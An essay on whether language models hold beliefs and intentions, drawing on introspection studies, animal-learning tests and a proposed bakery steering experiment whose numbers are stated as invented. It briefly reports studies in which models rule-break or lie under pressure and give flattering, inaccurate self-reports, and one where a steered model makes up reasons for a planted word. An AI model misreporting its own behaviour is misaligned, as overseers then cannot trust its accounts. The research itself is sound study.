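Training data contain only utterances, but Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

Andreas demonstrates this with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, without naming the author. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When he started the network with the average state for the first type of author, it wrote that author's propositions 89 percent of the time.

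The network as a whole has no coherent view of the encyclopedia's subject matter, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that when a model's training text comes from people who disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve any given proposition, and that the beliefs belong to the agents it models in context. He gives a similar reading of results on a test of questions that people often answer wrongly online. A language model gave truthful answers about 38 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

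If this is right, an interpreter has to ask whose expectations a measurement has found. Suppose a model is continuing a novel in which a waiter warns a guest with an almond allergy that the cake contains almonds. The waiter expects the guest to leave the cake alone, but earlier chapters have shown that the guest always does the opposite of what he is told. Forced continuation would show that the model expects the guest to eat the cake. That forecast is right for the novel, but if we attributed it to the waiter, he would seem to be trying to harm the guest. To explain the warning, we need the waiter's own expectation, which the model may represent without sharing, or accept only for the sake of the story.

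The same confusion could arise in an ordinary conversation if the model writes as an assistant character that it represents as naive about users. The model's own prediction of the user's reply would then differ from the prediction that explains the assistant's advice.

Andreas's scheme also allows for a model that writes purposeful text without means–end beliefs of its own. B is a belief about the current state of the world. The author uses expectations about what an utterance would achieve to get from B and D to I. A model could learn which intentions usually go with which beliefs and desires without working through that reasoning. Andreas notes that standard planning algorithms often involve branching search, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't reproduce in general.

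### When the model is the author

The best reply to Andreas is that his account fits training on other people's text, and developers now train models well beyond that. In the original training, the next word is already on the page and any mismatch counts as an error in the prediction, which puts the model in the position of Anscombe's detective. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, continues from its own words and receives a reward that depends on the result. Its predictions have no earlier text to match. If it gives "almonds" a probability of 0.9 as the assistant's next word, that is also the chance that the assistant will say "almonds", because the sampler uses that probability to pick the word.

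A prediction about the assistant is then a prediction about the model's own output, and making the prediction helps to make it true. The comparison with the encyclopedia is also weaker, because after further training the model writes mostly as one author instead of many.

But a self-fulfilling prediction may still not be an intention. The same network can also predict the user's words, and those predictions are only forecasts. To credit it with intentions, we would want evidence that it treats its predictions of the assistant's words differently. Even after reinforcement learning, the model might still be predicting what an author would write, with the only change being which author it predicts, for example one whose answers earn high rewards.

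### Putting words in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models consult their earlier internal states when asked what they meant to say. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in the model's reply with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

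In other runs, Lindsey planted a representation of "bread" in the model's activations before the reply. Lindsey made it by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. With "bread" planted, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. Planting the same representation after the reply, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect. So the model seems to check the word against something it computed beforehand, rather than judging from the sentence alone whether "bread" was a likely answer.

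A model that calls "bread" an accident treats the mismatch as the shopper would, as a mistake in what it did. However, Lindsey proposes a modest mechanism in which attention heads compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction of that word. Lindsey calls such predictions "intentions" in the assistant's case because the sampler draws from them. This check would measure only how likely the word was, and people often do likely things without meaning to. Someone who stutters, for example, may be able to predict the stutter. A better test would give a model a verbal tic that it could predict and ask whether it meant those words. If it claimed to have meant every word it found likely, the check would be tracking prediction.

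Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a similar doubt about another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models had to notice that someone had planted a concept in their activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported a planted concept in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart, so they may just have noticed that something was odd. Oddness could also explain the results with the filled-in word, since "bread" is odd after an unrelated sentence and planting "bread" beforehand makes it less odd.

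### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model with beliefs about its coming outputs might be able to report them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to name the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" without writing the continuation first. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new datasets, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared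 with 36.6 percent when Llama predicted it.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer ("Fuji") and then reads off the property it was asked about, such as the second letter ("u"). If so, a state that normally directs the output would serve as information about it, much like the function vectors that Williams thinks can change roles. This simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't compute a whole story before the first word. Although the training data covered only their most likely answers, the models' predictions also tracked how likely their second and third choices were. The models may therefore have some access to options they don't take, at least when the answers are short.

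Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation of the advantage. Models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, so a model can predict itself better than another model does without introspecting. When they asked models, without any fine-tuning, whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is. The models did no better than chance, even on their own text. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's result shows access to something outsiders lack, but argue that a model can simulate an answer without representing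 its own states as such. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on such access as mixed.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test, with nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, breaking rules and lying under pressure. They asked models how often they would do these things and correlated the answers with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering.

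We would expect this if the models were predicting how a typical AI assistant behaves, as on the author reading. But it applies only to what models say when asked. A model might have intentions that it can't report, just as Dong and colleagues' models carried more information about the length of their answers than they could state. In the evaluations with long tasks, the models also saw only the opening situation, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

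In another experiment that bears on direction of fit, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to change its behaviour. The new training data included no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. The predictions followed the behaviour, as beliefs should. To call them intentions, we would want to see the behaviour change because the prediction had changed. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to predict themselves changed their later behaviour, but fine-tuning alters a model in many ways at once, so the new predictions may not have caused the new behaviour.

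## How to test whether a means–end belief guides choice

Psychologists who study rats also have to find out whether an expectation drives behaviour. A hungry rat might press a lever because it expects food to follow, or because food has followed so many presses that the sight of the lever now sets off the movement. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed separating these explanations by changing what the action leads to and, independently, how much the animal wants the result. Both changes have counterparts for language models.

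### Two tests from animal learning

*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls Heyes and Dickinson's two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An animal meets the belief criterion if it shows knowledge of how the outcome depends on its action, and the desire criterion if it shows some sign of wanting the outcome. Behaviour that meets both is goal-directed. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, which past rewards have reinforced and which persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

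The classic test of desire comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats worked for sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. When the rats got the lever back, the group with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

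No food arrived during this last stage, so the rats couldn't learn by trial that pressing the lever led to food they now disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with the food's new value. A general effect of illness can't explain the difference either, since the control group had a similarly strong aversion to the other food.

To test for belief, experimenters break the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, following Balleine and Dickinson. A rat first learns to press a lever for a pellet. The experimenter then delivers the same pellets whether or not the rat presses, and the rat presses less. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, made the procedure precise by setting separate probabilities of reward for each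 second with a press and each second without one. In a more recent study, *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, both probabilities were 0.05 for one kind of pellet, so the outcome contrast was zero even though pellets still followed some presses.

The devaluation test and the contingency test can give different results, so neither can replace the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites an experiment in which damage to the insular cortex made rats less sensitive to devaluation of the outcome, but not to a break in the contingency between action and outcome. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, by contrast, rats that received the drug MK-801 adjusted to the outcome's value but seemed less sensitive to whether their action produced it. A simpler process might explain their adjustment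 to the outcome's value, because an animal's tendency to approach a signal for food also weakens when the food loses its value.

Reversing the contrast is a more demanding test than reducing it to zero. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, so food followed the signal again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would have had no reason to resume after getting food by not pecking.

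In most natural settings, approaching a sign of food is a good way to get food, so the pigeon's behaviour would have looked rational. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that telling rational behaviour from well-adapted reflexes requires looking at situations where actions don't have their usual consequences. Training could similarly make a language model's behaviour fit the consequences it usually has, without any expectation of those consequences.

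When an animal fails one of these tests, the result is harder to interpret. Dickinson and Dawson found that when hungry rats are made thirsty, they adjust how hard they work for sugar solution if they have previously consumed it while thirsty. Without that experience, an experimenter could mistake their unchanged effort for a habit. Balleine and colleagues found something similar in rats that had to perform two actions in sequence to get sucrose. After a single pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats cut back on the second action but not the first. They cut back on the first only after tasting sucrose again. The rats could have known all along what the first action led to without yet having learned that they no longer liked sucrose.

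### A proposed test for language models

The example of the cake with ground almonds would make a poor experiment because safety training gives a model a strong tendency to warn an allergic user, regardless of what it expects the warning to do. A harmless choice would be better. The experiment below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

A language model advises customers in a bakery. It can praise the almond cake (option A) or the lemon cake (option B), and the outcome O is that the customer buys the almond cake. The prompt contains a log of one customer's last twenty visits. On each visit, a coin toss decided which cake the assistant praised.

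| What the assistant praised | Compliant log: bought almond | Contrary log: bought almond |
|---|---|---|
| Almond (10 visits) | 8 | 2 |
| Lemon (10 visits) | 2 | 8 |

In both logs, the assistant praises each cake ten times and the customer buys each cake ten times. The logs differ only in which purchases go with which praise. A probe that detected only the stock, the customer's name or the number of almond cakes sold could not distinguish the logs. The coin toss also rules out that the assistant praised almond cake on days when the customer already wanted it.

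The first step is to use forced continuation to find out what the model expects. If it has learned from the compliant log, its continuations should have the customer buy almond cake about 80% of the time after praise for almond and 20% of the time after praise for lemon, a contrast D of 0.6. With the contrary log, D should be about −0.6. If the forecasts don't follow the logs, the model hasn't learned how purchases depend on praise, and there is no reason to continue the test.

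Next, the researchers train a probe to read the contrast from the activations h just before the model makes its recommendation:

$$\hat{D} = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe is trained on many logs with different contrasts, each labeled with the difference between the model's own forecasts. The prompt also includes the manager's instruction to sell either almond cake or lemon cake. Each instruction should appear equally often with each contrast, because otherwise the probe might learn to detect which cake the model is about to praise.

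Researchers should also test the probe in cases where something other than the customer's character produces the contrast. For example, the customer might read the recommendation on a faulty screen that swaps the names of the cakes. If the probe still works, it is detecting more than the customer's character.

The researchers can then steer the model. To lower the probe's reading from 0.6 to −0.6 while leaving the prompt unchanged, they replace h with

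$$h' = h - 1.2\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This changes $w \cdot h$ by exactly −1.2. The direction a probe finds may not be the one the model uses, so experimenters should also try transplanting activations from a run with the contrary log.

If the contrast guides the choice, the effect of steering should depend on what the manager wants. Let v be 1 if the manager wants to sell almond cake and −1 if the manager wants to sell lemon, and suppose that

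$$P(\text{praise almond}) = \sigma(4vD + 0.5)$$

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The 0.5 represents a slight leaning towards almond cake whatever the model expects. The table gives the chance that the model praises almond cake after reading the compliant log.

| Manager's aim | Without steering | Steering reverses the expectation | Steering acts directly on the output |
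|---|---|---|---|
| Sell almond | 95% | 13% | 13% |
| Sell lemon | 13% | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes a vector that only makes praise for almond less likely, lowering its log odds by 4.8 in each row. This has the same effect as reversing the expectation when the manager is almond-selling, but the opposite effect when the manager is lemon-selling. The comparison would help with the problem in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where steering might have increased the model's leaning towards answering without changing its confidence. A vector that made the model less keen to sell almond cake would also not raise the 13 percent in the lower row.

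This comparison would not rule out the possibility that steering makes the model itself contrary. Many of the training logs contain contrary customers, so the probe might find a direction for contrariness. A model steered along that direction might do the opposite of what the manager asked, which would also produce the results in the third column. To check, the researchers could add trials in which the customer has agreed to take whichever cake the assistant puts in the basket. If the manager wants to sell the almond cake, a contrary model would put in the lemon cake. The model would still put in the almond cake if steering had changed only its belief about how the customer reacts to praise.

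The researchers also need to control for wording, which they can do by swapping the names of the cakes, changing their order, rewriting the instructions and using other products. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect than the contrast vector. After steering, the researchers should repeat the forced continuations to check that the forecasts have reversed along with the choice.

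The two animal tests fit into the same design. If the customer in the log buys almond cake on five of the ten visits after each kind of praise, the contrast is zero, and the invented model's chance of praising almond should be 62 percent whatever the manager wants. Changing the manager's aim after the model has read the log is a form of devaluation, a method that works in people. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned which outcome followed when they tilted a vending machine left or right. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was worth fewer credits and had them choose without seeing any results. The model should likewise get no feedback during the test, so that it can't adjust by trial and error.

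If the choice doesn't reverse, the researchers may have changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. The result would suggest that the belief doesn't guide the choice only if steering had clearly reversed the model's forecasts and the model still recommended the same cake.

### The habit objection

A sceptic can accept that the model behaves as expected and still deny that it represents any outcome. Given the contrary log and a manager who wants to sell lemon, the model could find the visits that ended in a lemon purchase, identify what the assistant had usually praised in them, which is almond, and praise almond too. This rule gives the right answer for every combination of log and aim, and the model can follow it without representing what its own praise will lead to.

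In animals, too, simple learning can produce behavior that looks like foresight. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated planning experiments with apes and ravens, using a model that learns the values of actions and of the situations they lead to. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in the results, so those experiments don't rule out a simple associative explanation. Dolan and Dayan report that extensive training made both rats and people insensitive to devaluation, and a language model has had far more training than any raven. The tasks were simple, though, and the same action kept leading to the same outcome.

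A rule that responds correctly to every change of log and aim isn't a habit as Dolan and Dayan use the word, because habits persist when the outcome loses its value. The objection is that a flexible policy can work without representing the outcome. One way to answer it is to vary the task until no simple rule covers all the cases. The copying rule needs earlier visits to copy from, so it would fail if the model had to work out from a manual that the screen swaps the names of the cakes. Jonathan Bennett holds in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that explaining behaviour by belief and desire looks wrong when a single mechanism accounts for all of it. Such a mechanism gets harder to find as the cases become more varied.

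Steering is a second way to test whether the model merely copied praise from the log. Copying would not obviously require the direction that controls the model's forecasts of what customers buy, so if changing that direction reversed both the forecasts and the choice, copying would be a poor explanation. A weaker alternative would be that a feature for "the pairings in this log are reversed" affects the forecasts and the choice along separate paths, but that feature would itself carry information about how purchases depend on praise.

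A dispositionalist about belief can reply that the objection changes nothing. On this view, believing that praising lemon will sell almond cake is simply being disposed to behave in certain ways, including praising lemon when one wants to sell almond. If the model reliably does this as the logs, aims and wording change, it has the belief, whatever goes on inside it. Stalnaker's account supports a similar reply. If the copying rule failed outside the log, it would still not amount to the belief, but the reason would be that the dispositions it produced were too narrow.

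How we interpret the results therefore depends partly on what we think a belief is. Suppose the model's choices follow every change in log and aim, but no probe finds the contrast, or steering along the probe's direction does nothing. A dispositionalist can attribute the means–end belief. Someone who accepts Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use has to withhold judgment, because nobody has identified a representation that the model uses. If steering does produce the predicted reversal, the two views agree. They also agree that the forecast doesn't guide choice in a model that predicts the customer's purchases correctly but praises almond cake regardless, though they might disagree about whether that model has the belief.

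### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) that probes are the wrong place to start. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. They follow Michael Bratman, for whom accepting a claim means treating it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A caterer who doubts that a guest has a nut allergy might still accept that he does when planning the menu, but she wouldn't when betting on his medical history.

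Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. An observer therefore has to change the evidence or the stakes and see what the agent still treats as true. Friedman and Duede think current probes are far too coarse for this. An accepted claim can influence a model's output, cohere with other claims and appear in many domains, so a probe that tests for these properties could mistake an acceptance for a belief. They say that designing a dataset to separate the two is a research task in itself.

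Probes may also reflect the concepts researchers bring to them. For example, results on Othello change a great deal when researchers label squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

Friedman and Duede extend the argument to desire and intention. A desire might involve many tendencies, such as noticing relevant information or attending to reasons, and observing a system's choices in varied surroundings may reveal these better than reading its activations. On intention, Williams had treated the influence of an unchosen rhyme on the line as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available, so the same influence could be a sign of sophisticated planning. They think that examining the representation in isolation could not settle the question.

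They support their approach with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish alter their electric fields when they meet, to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. When they used the narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

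For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying four things: the training and system instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can see. They cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about an issue, their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the trait in question. They accept that the results may hold only in the contexts tested. They don't reject research on models' internals, but they don't expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

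The bakery test avoids part of this criticism because it measures a change in behaviour rather than counting a successful probe as a belief. The behaviour has to change in opposite directions under two aims. This makes the test fairly demanding, since suppressing one answer wouldn't be enough to pass it.

But a model that merely accepted the contrast would also pass this test. Suppose the model treats this customer as contrary because the manager would be furious about a lost sale. Its choices would follow the accepted contrast, and steering could reverse them. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the log the same. The manager might say in one version that a lost sale costs a few pennies and in another that it will close the shop. If the model believes the contrast, the probe's reading should stay at about 0.6 in both versions and change when the log gets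 longer and the evidence changes. If the model merely accepts it, the reading should change with the stakes. A probe can therefore help distinguish belief from acceptance, as long as researchers apply it across the contexts that Friedman and Duede recommend.

Belief itself may also depend on context. Friedman and Duede point out that on a fragmented view like Elga and Rayo's, different situations may bring out different beliefs. If a reading changes with the stakes, the change could then come from an acceptance or from another fragment of belief. This hardly matters for interpreting one recommendation, because the sign of the desire follows from whichever contrast guided that choice. But researchers who applied the same contrast to a conversation with different stakes could get the desire wrong.

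### The circularity worry

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, says that an animal's behaviour reveals what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. The bakery test seems to have the same problem. It identifies an expectation by its effect on choice, but the inference assumes that the model wants to sell the cake the manager named. We can hardly use a belief to discover a desire that we had to assume in order to find the belief.

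Varying the log and the manager's aim independently doesn't fully remove the circularity. The choice depends on the product of v and D, and

$$(-v)(-D) = vD$$

So the choices in every combination would equally fit a model that wants the opposite of what the manager asks and draws the opposite conclusion from every log, as in the problem of the guardian and the saboteur. The basket trials would narrow the possibilities, since a model that wanted the opposite would put the wrong cake in the basket. But this assumes the model understands what putting a cake in the basket does.

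Forced continuation measures D without relying on the model's choices. If the forecasts agree with the log, the model isn't reading it backwards. We then know D without assuming anything about v, and can infer the sign of v from the choice. Independent variation is still necessary because the forecasts alone wouldn't show that the model uses them when it chooses.

The test requires forecasts that express what the model expects, not what it would like. The researchers can check this by comparing forecasts for the same log under the two aims. If the model predicts more almond sales when its manager wants to sell almond cake, something like wishful thinking is affecting the measure of belief. Acceptance that varies with the stakes could cause the same problem, because changing v would then also change D.

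A critic could still suppose that the model's forecasts are reversed in some further way that cancels out. Allen and Bekoff raised this kind of objection to Heyes and Dickinson, pointing out that nobody can test a belief attribution in isolation, because one can always save it by changing the background assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and defended their criteria as practically useful rather than as a logical proof. In the bakery example, the critic would need a separate assumption for each of the forecasts, the basket trials and the effects of steering, so it would be simpler to suppose that the model expects the praise to sell the cake.
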